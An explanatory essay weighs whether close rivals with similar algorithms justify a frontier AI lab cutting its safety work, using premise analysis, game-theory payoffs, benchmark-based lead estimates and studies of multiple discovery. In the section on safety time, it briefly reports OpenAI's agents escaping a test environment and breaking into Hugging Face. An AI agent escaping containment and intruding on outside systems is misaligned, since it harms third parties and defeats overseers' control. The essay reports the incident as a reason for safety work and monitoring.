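# Racing between frontier AI labs: should rivals with similar algorithms lead a lab to shorten its safety work?

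## The argument for hurrying when rivals are close

An AI race is a competition among developers in which each one sets its pace partly by how fast it believes the others are moving. The main competitors are frontier labs, which are companies or institutes that train AI models at or near the highest current capability. They include OpenAI, Anthropic and Google in the United States and DeepSeek and Moonshot in China. When a lab finds a better way to train models, its staff have to ask whether a rival has found it too, or will soon find or steal it. If they think so, they may decide to train the next model sooner and spend less time making it safe. Lab leaders, government officials and academics disagree about whether that decision is sound.

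### What a lab needs to build a model

A lab trains a model by repeating a simple adjustment step a huge number of times on a vast body of data. Pre-training, the first stage, takes weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026). In post-training, the lab refines the model, for example by rewarding the answers that people prefer. Training produces a set of weights, the numbers that make up the model. Anyone who has the weights can run the model without training it. Nobody writes these numbers by hand. In *An Alien Mind* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, describes AI as "grown more than designed". He says that large training runs are experiments and that the results sometimes surprise the people who run them.

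A lab needs computing power, data and algorithms. An algorithmic insight is a technique or design idea that gives more capability from the same computing power. One example is the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a study for the research organisation RAND, estimates that such insights roughly tripled the computing efficiency of language models each year between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a lab whose methods are a year out of date would need about three times the computing power to get the same result.

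A thief who steals a model's weights has a working model the same day. Stealing an insight provides nothing to run, but the thief can use it in every model it trains from then on, provided it also has the chips, data and engineers. Copying a model through distillation, which means training another model on its outputs, costs less. Distillation can help a rival follow the leader but cannot by itself put the rival ahead, because it requires a stronger model to learn from.

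### What safety time consists of

Safety time is the months a lab spends on safety research, testing and security before it trains or releases its next model. The lab spends some of that time on evaluations, which test for dangerous abilities, and on red-teaming, in which people or automated systems attack the model to find its weaknesses. It may also write a safety case, a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is acceptably safe in a given setting.

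A recent example gives an idea of how much time and computing power safety work can take. In July 2026 OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Early evidence also suggested that a coming model, Astra, might have critical hacking abilities. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company then stopped reinforcement learning, a form of post-training, for two weeks on the latest models it meant to deploy, and kept its largest planned run on hold for longer. Engineers used the time to isolate risky workloads from the internet, attack their own research environment and extend automated monitoring to more training runs. The monitoring alone uses roughly a fifth as much computing power as the models it monitors.

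So safety work uses chips and time that a lab could have spent on getting ahead. The University of Chicago's *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* explains that the economists Ethan Bueno de Mesquita, Wioletta Dziuda and Mattias Polborn build their model of competing AI firms around this trade-off. The trade-off is not perfect, because capability research can also help safety work. Pachocki points out that monitoring a model's written reasoning became possible only because capability research had produced models that reason in writing.

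### The argument in five premises

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, made a careful version of this argument in an early 2025 interview with the newsletter ChinaTalk. He said that if the United States were two years ahead of China, it could perhaps spend six months making its own systems safe. If the two were level, each would have to fear both that the other would build an unsafe system and that the other would dominate it, "a very bad dilemma where there are no options". He proposed widening the lead with export controls on chips, not cutting safety work. American officials have argued more bluntly for speed. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth has stated that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment", alignment being the work of making AI systems behave as people intend. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September 2026, "We can't pause.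 You can't, because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios, *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race*, 2026).

Applied to a single lab, the reasoning needs five premises:

1. A rival has similar algorithms, or soon will.
2. With those algorithms the rival can soon train a comparable system.
3. If this lab takes its full safety time, the rival's system arrives first.
4. That would be worse than this lab arriving first with less safety work.
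5. Cutting safety time would in fact put this lab first.

Therefore the lab should cut its safety time.

The argument works only if all five premises are true. Pachocki's essay offers some support for premise 1, since it treats new algorithms largely as discoveries that labs make on the way to larger computers. If that is right, labs with similar computers should find similar ideas, but we still wouldn't know how many months apart. Premise 2 does not follow from premise 1 because, as Brass-Gershovich and colleagues stress, a training recipe is of little use to a lab that lacks the means to carry it out.

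The moral case for hurrying rests mostly on premise 4, and Anthropic has published a similar claim. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary rulebook for catastrophic risks, warns that if one developer paused while others pressed on without strong protections, the world could end up less safe, because the least careful developers would set the pace and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research. Anthropic adds that this situation has not yet arisen. The passage also concerns a lab that stops, not one that takes twelve months instead of six. Pachocki says the strongest reason for speed is that the world will need powerful, aligned AI to defend itself against other AI. That reason favours having a capable system early only if the system is aligned, and a lab needs time for safety work to find that out.

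Two law professors, Arbel and Tokson (2026), make the most direct attack on the idea of a race in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that there is no finish line, so arriving first brings only a brief advantage. They also argue that "racing ahead often accelerates competitors rather than leaving them behind", which bears on premise 5. Their best example is o1, OpenAI's first reasoning model, released in September 2024. OpenAI kept its methods secret, but the release proved that the approach worked, and DeepSeek had its own reasoning model four months later.

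Arbel and Tokson write about the United States and China, but the mechanism applies equally to two labs in the same city. Their case is weakest on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems. They accept that this could in principle make a lead permanent but doubt that it will, because returns to research usually diminish and chips and electricity would run short. Pachocki, who can see OpenAI's internal results, strongly expects that current progress could lead to self-improvement. If a lead of a few months at that point could become a lasting one, it would matter which lab got there first.

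### Lab A and Lab B

Suppose Lab A has found a new training algorithm and plans twelve months of safety work before it releases a model trained with it. Lab A believes that Lab B is six months behind. Training takes both labs equally long, so Lab B's release date depends on how much safety work Lab B does.

| Lab B's safety time | Lab B arrives | What Lab A must do to be first |
|---|---|---|
| None | Month 6 | Cut more than six of its twelve months |
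| 3 months | Month 9 | Cut more than three months |
| 6 months | Month 12 | Cut slightly, to avoid a tie |
| 12 months | Month 18 | Cut nothing |

Lab A comes first whenever its safety work takes less time than its lead plus Lab B's safety work. To establish premise 3, Lab A therefore has to estimate how long Lab B plans to spend on safety work, as well as knowing that Lab B is six months behind. It will usually know much less about Lab B's plans than about its own lead.

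Lab B can respond by cutting its own safety work. If Lab A cuts to eight months because it expects Lab B to spend three, Lab B might spend only one and arrive at month 7, and Lab A would have to cut again. This undercutting ends when Lab A spends just under six months, because Lab B cannot arrive before month 6 even if it does no safety work. If Lab A had no lead, the two labs could push each other down to no safety work, which is the arithmetic behind Amodei's dilemma.

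Some safety researchers also treat a lead as time for safety work in their plans. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, sorts strategies by the time available: ten years under strong international cooperation, one to three years if the US government secures a lead, and two to nine months if a leading company can rely only on its own lead. Lab A, with its six months, is in the last group.

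### Deadline and safety time

People who say that a close rival "shortens safety timelines" may mean the deadline or safety time. The deadline is the date by which some lab will have built a dangerous system, whatever this lab does. Safety time is how long this lab chooses to spend on safety work. News about a rival is evidence about the deadline. If Lab A thought Lab B was eighteen months behind and then learns that the gap is six months, the earliest date at which Lab B could have a dangerous system moves from month 18 to month 6.

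That news doesn't determine how long Lab A should work on safety. Some of its safety work protects people only from Lab A's own model, and Lab A can still finish that in twelve months, though it would then arrive second. Other work would help whichever lab arrives first, such as a monitoring method that Lab B could adopt, or repairs to software that any strong model might attack. That work is most valuable if it is done before month 6, so the nearer deadline is a reason to move more people and chips onto it now. The early deadline justifies spending less time on safety only if premises 3, 4 and 5 also hold.

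Hurrying can also make the first dangerous system arrive sooner. If Lab A cuts its safety work to five months and its model turns out to be dangerous, the first dangerous system arrives at month 5, a month before Lab B could have built one.

### What a lab will do, what serves it, and what lowers the risk

Game theory describes situations in which each player's best choice depends on what the others choose. A Nash equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player would do better by changing only its own choice. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) includes a simple game in which two evenly matched companies each develop AI either safely or unsafely throughout. Unsafe development earns more points if nothing goes wrong, but the company that chooses it may lose everything. The table gives the payoffs, in the game's points, when the probability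 of that loss is 30% and when it is 70%.

| Company 1 | Company 2 | Payoffs at 30% risk (1, 2) | Payoffs at 70% risk (1, 2) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | Safe | 59, 59 | 59, 59 |
| Safe | Unsafe | 5.4, 85.1 | 5.4, 36.5 |
| Unsafe | Safe | 85.1, 5.4 | 36.5, 5.4 |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | 47.6, 47.6 | 20.4, 20.4 |

At 30% risk, each company does better by choosing Unsafe. It gets 85.1 rather than 59 if the other chooses Safe, and 47.6 rather than 5.4 if the other chooses Unsafe. Both therefore choose Unsafe and get less than the 59 they would have had if both had chosen Safe. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* used the same term for the labs' own position in July 2026, when more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had signed a petition for an international way to slow development. At 70% risk, each company does best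 by matching the other's choice, so there are two equilibria and the outcome depends on what each company expects the other to do. The switch comes at a risk of about 51%, and above about 92% the only stable outcome is for both to choose Safe.

The equilibrium predicts what a lab will do only if the players calculate well and care about nothing but their payoffs. Whether a lab will hurry is also a different question from whether hurrying serves it, since frightened people may hurry even when it does them no good. Nor can this game settle what lowers the risk for everyone, because an accident lowers only the payoff of the company that caused it, and the game doesn't count people outside the two companies. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) makes the general point that competitive behaviour can be rational for each developer without giving the best safety for all. It adds that competition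 need not reduce safety, because liability, coordination and the commercial value of reliable systems can all change the incentives.

The word "worse" in premise 4 is ambiguous between these questions. If Lab B arriving first would be worse for Lab A's investors, the argument shows at most that hurrying serves Lab A. To show that hurrying is right for everyone else, Lab A would have to compare the chance of disaster from its own rushed system with the chance from Lab B's, and it has an obvious interest in the result.

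Pachocki's essay gives a reason for one lab to hurry but does not extend it to the whole field. Pachocki writes that OpenAI directs its research towards recursive self-improvement because it believes there is no other way to stay at the frontier. A few lines later, Pachocki declines to endorse greatly accelerating such research, especially in the short term, as the right course for the research community as a whole.

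## How far apart labs are, and what a shared algorithm does to the gap

Premise 2 of the argument for hurrying is that a rival with similar algorithms can soon train a comparable system. To test it, a lab needs to know how many months "soon" means. A lab's lead is how many months earlier than its rival it would reach a given capability. Labs rarely announce when they reach a capability, so researchers have to estimate leads from test scores, release dates and computing power.

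### Leads from test scores

Researchers usually measure the gap between labs as the time one takes to match another's score on a benchmark, a fixed set of tasks. If Lab A releases a model in March that scores 60, and Lab B first matches that score in July, Lab B was four months behind. Researchers measure the gap in time rather than points because ten points may take a year to gain on one benchmark and a month on another.

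Benchmarks wear out, though. Models reach the top of most tests within months or a few years, and labs often report results on different ones. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put models and tests on a single scale to get round this. They assume that a model of capability C, taking a benchmark of difficulty D, scores

σ(α(C − D))

where σ is an S-shaped curve from 0 to 100% and α sets how steeply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A model whose capability equals the difficulty scores 50%. They fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, so two models can have comparable values of C even if they never took the same test.

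The best models gained about 0.55 units a year on this scale. In late 2025 the top ten, which included models from OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI, were within about 0.2 units of each other. At 0.55 units a year, that gap is a little over four months of progress, and Ho and colleagues conclude that these labs were probably a few months apart.

The research group Epoch AI found that the best score on its Epoch Capabilities Index has risen almost twice as fast since April 2024 as it did before. A gap of a given number of points therefore now equals about half as many months as it used to. This means a follower can get closer in months without getting any closer in points.

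### The newest figures

Most published estimates compare open-weight models, whose weights anyone can download, with closed models, which people can use only through the developer's service. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) counts the days open-weight models took to match scores closed models had already reached. Epoch AI makes a similar comparison with its index. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* and *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), estimate the gap in hacking ability. *How far behind are open models?* uses 17 benchmarks and separates the nine public ones from the eight private ones, whose questions outsiders cannot see.

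| Source | What it compares | How far open-weight models trail |
|---|---|---|
| Raschka | Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 3 December 2026 | 93 days |
| Raschka | Amazon's Ergo, on the same day | 177 days |
| Epoch AI | General capability, average since January 2026 | 4 months |
| Epoch AI | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | 6 to 7 months |
| AISI | Cybersecurity, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro | 4 to 7 months |
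| *How far behind are open models?* | Public benchmarks | 4 to 6 months |
| *How far behind are open models?* | Private benchmarks | 8 to 10 months |

The lag depends heavily on the test. Followers look closer to the leader on public benchmarks, probably in part because developers can train models on the questions or close copies of them. Distillation may also narrow the measured gap. A lab that fears a rival's hacking ability should use the lags measured on cybersecurity tests, which are longer than the three months Raschka gives for the best open-weight model.

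The lag can also change abruptly, and a single release can apparently remove most of it, at least on some tests. *How far behind is open-source AI?* matches each leading open-weight model to the earliest closed model with the same score on an index from the testing firm Artificial Analysis. DeepSeek V3, from December 2024, trailed by 9.8 months, the widest gap on record, while the later DeepSeek V4 Pro trailed by 2.2 months. Yet *How far behind are open models?* dates the smallest gap to about January 2025, when DeepSeek released R1, one month after V3.

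The gaps among the top closed labs may be too small to measure well. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 23 October 2026) lists the scores that Artificial Analysis had given the leading models. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 had 58 and Kimi had 55, while Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon all had 53. Opus 5.5 therefore led Anthropic's own Fable 5.1 by as much as it led the OpenAI and Google models.

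### Models that the public has not seen

Test scores show when labs released their models, which may be long after they built them. If Lab A releases a model three months before Lab B releases a comparable one, but Lab A held its model back for five months and Lab B for only one, Lab A's real lead is seven months.

OpenAI finished pre-training GPT-4 about seven months before releasing it, and kept its first reasoning model, o1, secret for about ten months. Both cases come from Buck's essay *How useful is the information you get from working inside an AI company?*, which the safety organisation Redwood Research published in May 2026. DeepSeek's reasoning model came out four months after o1's release, so about fourteen months after OpenAI had an early version of o1.

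Buck thinks that companies now release models soon after finishing and testing them, because competitors are close. Newer evidence from Anthropic suggests that the gap between internal and public models can still be large. In December 2026 Jared Kaplan, the company's chief science officer, published charts of its models' progress. The charts end with three unreleased models, dated August, September and November, according to 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese report on them. The November model scores well above Fable 5.2, the strongest model Anthropic has released. OpenAI has also shown results for an unreleased November model.

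An outsider can't tell from these charts which lab is ahead. They plot pre-training loss, which measures how well a model can compress text before any post-training (Kaplan 2026, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*). Faisal (2026) reports in *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve* that each lab measures loss on its own data and in its own units, so only the shapes of the two companies' curves are comparable. Pre-training loss also leaves out everything a model gains from reinforcement learning.

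A lab therefore knows how long it has held back its own models but has to guess how long its rival has done so. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposes that labs publish, among other things, how they divide their computing power. If rivals published this, the lab would have more evidence for its guess.

### How fast algorithms improve

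Algorithmic progress is the fall in the computing power needed to train a model to a given capability.

Ho and colleagues estimate the rate by assuming that capability grows with the logarithm of training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations in training:

C = s ln F + b

Here F is training compute, s is how much capability extra compute adds, and b is the quality of the algorithms. The estimate of s, an average of 0.168, comes from families of models that Meta trained with one recipe at several sizes. Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.297 a year, so the compute needed for a fixed capability fell by a factor of e^(0.297/0.168), or about six, each year.

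This is a rough number. Only three families had enough data to estimate s, and their estimated yearly gains were fourfold, fivefold and twentyfold. With statistical error included, the range is from no gain to fiftyfold. The threefold rate that Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give is lower, but it describes older models.

Researchers also disagree about how much of the progress at the frontier comes from algorithms. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities. Most Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, used fewer than 10^26 operations in training, and outsiders have usually overestimated this number. Kaplan still describes computing power as perhaps the most important resource for AI research.

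Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about frontier models. They analyzed the scores of 809 models on MMLU-Pro, a broad test, and separated the effects of training compute, release period and developer. The models were released between October 2022 and March 2025. Compute explained 80 to 90% of performance at the frontier, and the best model at the end of the period used nearly 5,000 times as much training compute as the best at the start.

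Part of the conflict arises because their data stop in March 2025, when reasoning models were still new, while Kaplan's account covers later models. A lab judging its rivals in late 2026 should therefore give Kaplan's account more weight. That account also makes premise 2 more plausible because, if it is right, a rival that learns a valuable algorithm can close more of the gap without buying more chips.

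### Converting an insight into months

An algorithmic insight is worth the time that ordinary progress would take to deliver the same gain. If the field's algorithms become g times as efficient each year, after t months they have improved by a factor of g^(t/12). Setting that equal to k, the factor by which the insight improves efficiency, gives

t = 12 × ln k / ln g

A secret insight gives a lab a shorter lead when the whole field improves faster. If efficiency across the field grows sixfold a year, an insight that doubles efficiency (k = 2) is worth 12 × 0.693 / 1.792, or about 4.6 months. If it grows threefold a year, the same insight is worth about 7.6 months.

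A rival can also catch up by using more chips. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues estimate that training compute for frontier models grows roughly fivefold a year. With algorithms also improving sixfold a year, a lab's effective compute (its computing power multiplied by the efficiency of its algorithms) grows about thirtyfold. The last column of the table uses this combined rate, which better indicates how long the rival would need to reach the leader's present capability.

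| Gain in efficiency from the insight | Months, algorithms ×3 a year | Months, algorithms ×6 a year | Months, algorithms ×6 and compute ×5 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 4.4 | 2.7 | 1.4 |
| 2 times | 7.6 | 4.6 | 2.4 |
| 4 times | 15.1 | 9.3 | 4.9 |
| 10 times | 25.2 | 15.4 | 8.1 |

Because the yearly rate is uncertain, the number of months is too. At fiftyfold a year, the top of Ho and colleagues' range, ordinary work would match a doubling in about two months. At the bottom of the range there is no progress, so ordinary work would never match it.

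The rate may also be rising. *Research acceleration runs into physical compute limits* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, found that Anthropic's overall capabilities progress doubled between October 2025 and October 2026. METR measured overall capabilities at one company, so its result does not give a new value for g. If algorithmic progress across the field did double in speed, every figure in the first two columns of months would halve.

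Lab A can use the formula to estimate how much of its lead remains after Lab B finds the same algorithm. Suppose that the algorithm doubles efficiency and that efficiency across the field grows sixfold a year, leaving aside growth in compute. The algorithm then adds about 4.6 months to Lab A's lead. If Lab A was already six months ahead before its discovery, its lead grew to about 10.6 months and returns to six when Lab B finds the algorithm. If the six months already included the algorithm's benefit, the lead falls to about 1.4 months. In both cases, Lab A keeps the part of its lead that came from other things.

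### What the rival still lacks

Suppose both labs have the same algorithm but Lab B has a third as much computing power. Lab B needs a threefold gain to match Lab A's model. Algorithmic progress of sixfold a year would provide that gain in about 7.4 months, or 3.9 months if Lab B's computing power also grew fivefold a year. Lab B could instead train for longer. If Lab A's run takes two months, Lab B's would take six and finish four months later.

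The shortage also slows Lab B's research, because staff need chips to test their ideas. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula in which the speed of software progress is proportional to

(research labour)^0.55 × (research compute)^0.45

With the same labour and a third of the research compute, Lab B would progress at about 61% of Lab A's speed, so the gap would widen even though both started with the same algorithm. Similarly, O'Shei points out that AI systems that write code can prepare an experiment in hours, but the team still has to wait for time on the chips.

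Some algorithms also give more benefit at larger scale. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues, 2025) compares transformers with LSTMs, an older network design, by training small versions of each. The LSTM needed 7.9 times as much compute as the transformer to reach a modest level of accuracy in predicting text, and 29 times as much to reach a higher level. If the trend holds up to the larger training runs of 2023, switching from LSTMs to early transformers would reduce the compute needed by a factor of about 352.

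That switch, together with a better balance between model size and training data, made up 88% of the efficiency gains that Gundlach and colleagues could account for, measured on a logarithmic scale. The other improvements they tested together raised efficiency less than tenfold. They conclude that labs with more computing power have gained more from the same algorithms. Their largest transformers had only 29 million parameters, the adjustable numbers in a network, so the figure of 352 depends on a long extrapolation.

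A lab with few chips may not recognise a valuable idea. *Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) tested scale-dependent advances on a small model and found that they at best did nothing and at worst made it slightly less capable. A poorly equipped rival could learn the leader's method, try it, see no improvement and drop it.

Scale dependence matters much less between two frontier labs. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, illustrates it with invented numbers: a technique improves efficiency by 1.1 times in a run of 10^20 operations and by 4 times in a run of 10^25. If the benefit rises smoothly between those points, a lab with a third of the larger budget still gains about 3.5 times. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, the difference is worth less than a month of progress. Lab B would lose far more time from having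 fewer chips than from the algorithm working slightly less well on them.

Data and engineering skill can also separate labs. Gundlach and colleagues cite a comparison of training datasets in which most older collections of web text were within a factor of three of each other in efficiency. A factor of three is worth more than seven months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate. Mertens and colleagues found that within single companies, after allowing for release period, models at the 90th percentile turned compute into test performance 41 times as efficiently as models at the 10th. Some of that spread reflects deliberate choices, such as specialising a model for certain tasks, but the spread suggests that access to a company's methods does not guarantee a good result.

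The form of an insight also affects how quickly a rival can use it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues note that a researcher can explain some tuning tricks in a few sentences, while a custom training pipeline may run to tens of thousands of lines of code. Lab B could use the trick within days but might need months to rebuild the pipeline, even if it knew what the pipeline did.

A lab with more chips can also get more out of a finished model. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, describes models that keep improving when given far more compute for a task than they used on any task in training. Two labs with equally good weights could then have unequal systems, because one had the chips to let its model work longer on each problem.

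### How much labs keep secret

A shared algorithm matters most if the gap between labs comes from secret algorithms. In the 2024 essay series *Situational Awareness*, Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued that such algorithms would be decisive. He believed the labs were then developing the key ideas for much more capable AI, and that China could obtain those ideas because of weak security.

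Buck thinks AI companies have little "secret sauce". Buck estimates that an outside safety researcher would have to see about two and a half months into the future to learn as much as someone working inside a frontier lab, which is close to the median estimate of the company staff Buck had asked. Buck considers algorithms and network designs the least important part of the insider's advantage, behind knowledge of safety practices and of what the models can do.

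Buck's main evidence is that open-weight models are not far behind, although their developers have less compute and worse data. This evidence is weaker than it looks, as Buck partly concedes, because those developers probably used a lot of distillation. Distillation can bring a model close to the leader's scores even when the lab that made it is further behind in algorithms. The estimate of two and a half months is also about information useful for making AI safe, so Lab A cannot use it as an estimate of its lead over Lab B.

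Mertens and colleagues found lasting differences between developers, which explained 14 to 18% of the variation in performance. DeepSeek got 2.3 times as much from its compute as small developers did, and Microsoft got about 60 times as much. But these advantages mattered mainly for smaller, cheaper models. At the frontier, differences in compute were far more important in the years they studied.

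The disagreement is partly about typical secrets versus exceptional ones. Most secrets may be worth a few months or less, while a rare one is worth a year or more. A tenfold gain equals about fifteen months of algorithmic progress at the sixfold rate. Buck's list of important secrets includes using reinforcement learning to train models that reason in writing, the advance behind o1. Buck has heard that OpenAI wrongly assumed other companies already knew about it.

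Buck also expects the balance to change if AI systems begin to speed up a leading lab's research. A lab that felt safely ahead would have less reason to release its best models, and outsiders would learn less about its methods. Rivals would then find it harder to judge the size of its lead, while each month of that lead would represent more progress.

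## Evidence that labs discover the same algorithms independently

Premise 1 of the argument for hurrying is that a rival has similar algorithms or soon will. A rival can steal them or discover them independently. Better security can make theft harder, but if other labs are likely to find the same algorithm on their own, Lab A can keep it exclusive only for a limited time, however well it guards the secret.

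### What counts as independent

Independent discovery means that two teams reach the same result without either learning it from the other. Suppose Lab B starts using a new training algorithm three months after Lab A found it. Lab B may have copied it from a leaked document. Or staff at both labs may have read the same papers and taken the same next step. That is still independent discovery, but it depends on shared ancestry, meaning the earlier work that both teams built on. Or Lab B may have heard only that Lab A had succeeded, which prompted it to return to an approach it had given up and do the work itself.

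Even if Lab A keeps a success quiet to avoid prompting its rivals, they can still draw on papers that everyone has already read.

It is often hard to tell afterwards whether two people discovered something independently or one copied the other. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed ways to vulcanise rubber, for instance, but Hancock apparently started only after getting a sample of Goodyear's rubber and working out how it was made. Potter (2025), who had to make many such judgements, gives this example in *How Common Is Multiple Invention?*

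### Lists of multiple discoveries

Sociologists have collected cases of multiple discovery for more than a century. In *Are Inventions Inevitable?*, Ogburn and Thomas (1922) listed 148 inventions that several people had made independently at about the same time. According to Kelly (2010), they searched scientists' biographies, letters and notebooks for cases between 1420 and 1901. Five men claimed the steamboat, and at least six claimed to have applied electricity to the railway. Ogburn and Thomas thought earlier inventions had made the electric railway almost unavoidable: "Given the railroad and electric motors, is not the electric railroad inevitable?"

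The sociologist Robert Merton collected 264 cases of scientists independently making the same discovery. In *Resistance to the Systematic Study of Multiple Discoveries in Science*, he argued that a discovery becomes virtually inevitable when the necessary knowledge and tools have accumulated and enough investigators are paying attention to the problem. Frontier labs seem to meet both conditions. Their researchers read the same papers, use similar chips and software, and all want more capability from each unit of computing power.

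Clancy points out in *How common is independent discovery?* that such lists cannot show how common simultaneous discovery is, because their compilers looked only for discoveries made by more than one team and never counted those made by just one. This undermines the very strong conclusions some writers have drawn from the lists, such as Lemley's claim in *The Myth of the Sole Inventor* that two or more independent teams invented almost all significant new technologies at nearly the same time.

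Potter dealt with this by starting from a list that somebody else had made for another purpose, Wikipedia's timeline of historic inventions, which gave about 190 entries for the years 1800 to 1970. For 105 of them, or 55%, Potter found that somebody else had described a workable version, made a serious attempt or succeeded. For 72, or 38%, there was more than one success or near-success. The lower figure is the better guide for Lab A, because a rival needs more than an untested idea to train a better model. The higher figure includes cases like the transistor, for which Julius Lilienfeld filed a patent in 1926 but probably never built a working device.

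### The chance model

A simple model of luck produces many multiple discoveries without making any single discovery inevitable. The historian Derek de Solla Price proposed it, and the psychologist Dean Keith Simonton tested it. Many teams look for an idea and each has a small chance of finding it. If m is the average number of teams that find an idea, the chance that exactly n teams find it follows the Poisson distribution:

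P(n) = e^(−m) mⁿ / n!

Nobody finds the idea with probability e^(−m), and exactly one team finds it with probability m e^(−m). Among the ideas that somebody finds, the share found more than once is therefore

(1 − e^(−m) − m e^(−m)) / (1 − e^(−m))

Lab A already knows that it has found the idea, so it needs to estimate the chance that at least one other team finds it too. In this model, that chance is 1 − e^(−m).

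| m | Ideas that nobody finds | Discoveries made more than once | Chance that a given finder has company |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 95% | 2.5% | 5% |
| 0.85 | 43% | 37% | 57% |
| 1 | 37% | 42% | 63% |
| 2 | 14% | 69% | 86% |
| 3 | 5% | 84% | 95% |

The last column is higher than the one before it because an idea that four teams find counts as one discovery but has four finders. If the model holds and 42% of discoveries are multiples, there is a 63% chance that another team has found or will find a given lab's secret.

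Merton listed 179 discoveries with two finders, 51 with three and 17 with four. In a Poisson distribution with mean m, the ratio of threes to twos is m/3, so m is roughly 0.85. Simonton's *Abstracts 1-199* summarizes a 1978 paper in which the Poisson distribution predicted almost all the variation in the lists of Merton and of Ogburn and Thomas. Simonton inferred that people fail to make a large share of possible discoveries, and that luck matters too much for either genius or inevitability to explain the pattern. A second paper, on 579 multiples and 789 scientists and inventors, again found the most support for chance, and the second most for the theory that discoveries follow from the state of knowledge.

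The model fits less well for discoveries with many finders. The ratio of four-finder to three-finder discoveries should be m/4, but Merton's counts then imply that m is 1.33, not 0.85. *Is Science Inevitable?* (Li, Lin and Wu, 2025) tested the model on Merton's list, Simonton's later list of 1,434 multiples, 880 cases from a database of protein structures, and 624 groups of breakthrough papers. All four datasets had more discoveries with many finders than a Poisson distribution predicts.

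One would expect a long tail if m varies from idea to idea, with many finders for a few ideas and hardly any for most. In that case Lab A can't learn much from an average value of m and has to ask how many teams are likely to be looking for this particular algorithm.

Li and colleagues identified their breakthrough groups by finding papers that had displaced the same earlier paper in later citations. Alan Turing and Alonzo Church, for example, both reworked Kurt Gödel's incompleteness theorems in the 1930s. The method selects papers that build on the same earlier work, but it cannot establish that the teams were unaware of each other. *Uncovering simultaneous breakthroughs with a robust measure of disruptiveness* (2025) used a related search and reports a hand check of 80 papers, 64 of which belonged to simultaneous discoveries. Of the 64, only 34 were independent, and the other 30 came from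 authors who had spread one finding over several papers.

### Rates in ordinary and important research

Studies that start from all the work in a field, several of which Clancy reviews, usually find far fewer multiples than Potter did. In 1966 the sociologist Warren Hagstrom asked 1,947 academics whether they had been scooped. Although 63% had been scooped at least once in their careers, only 1.2% had been scooped on their current project. If the average project was half finished, the chance of being scooped was about 2.5% per project. In evolutionary medicine, Painter and colleagues looked for new technical terms that several papers had introduced in the same year. They found 197 among 3,488, or 5.6%, which Clancy thinks is too high because some pairs of papers had the same author.

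The best data come from structural biology, where scientists work out the shapes of proteins. Teams must deposit each finished structure in a public database, which keeps it hidden for some months until publication. In *Scooped! Estimating Rewards for Priority in Science*, Hill and Stein (2025) used these deposits to find cases where two teams had finished the same structure before either could read the other's result. They found 1,611 such races between 1999 and 2017, involving 5% of all projects.

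The rate in patent records is much lower. Until 2013 the United States gave a patent to the first inventor, not the first applicant, so its patent office had to rule when two applicants claimed the same invention. Clancy compares 1,329 such rulings with 6.3 million successful applications, a rate of 0.02%. This is probably an undercount. Michaël Bikard, who studies simultaneous discovery, told INSEAD Knowledge that the patent system, unlike science, doesn't let several teams share credit, so teams that came second leave less trace.

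The rates of 2 to 5% are weaker evidence against premise 1 than they seem, because they describe typical projects and a lab worries most about its best ideas. In structural biology, the most popular group of similar proteins attracted almost 50 times as many submissions as the median group. Proteins that two teams solved independently also earned more citations over five years than the others (26 against 17). Potter's 38% fits this pattern because it comes from a list of the most important inventions of 170 years.

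Clancy infers that ideas are most likely to be discovered more than once when people can recognise their importance in advance. Among frontier labs, that would include any method that promises cheaper training or fixes an obvious fault. An idea that looked unpromising until someone tried it at large scale may stay secret for much longer, especially if it gives little benefit in small experiments, like some of the algorithms Gundlach and colleagues tested. Potter is less sure about this distinction, because the list of 190 includes inventions whose value became clear only later, and its overall rate of multiple discovery is still high. But Potter did not calculate separate rates for those inventions and the rest.

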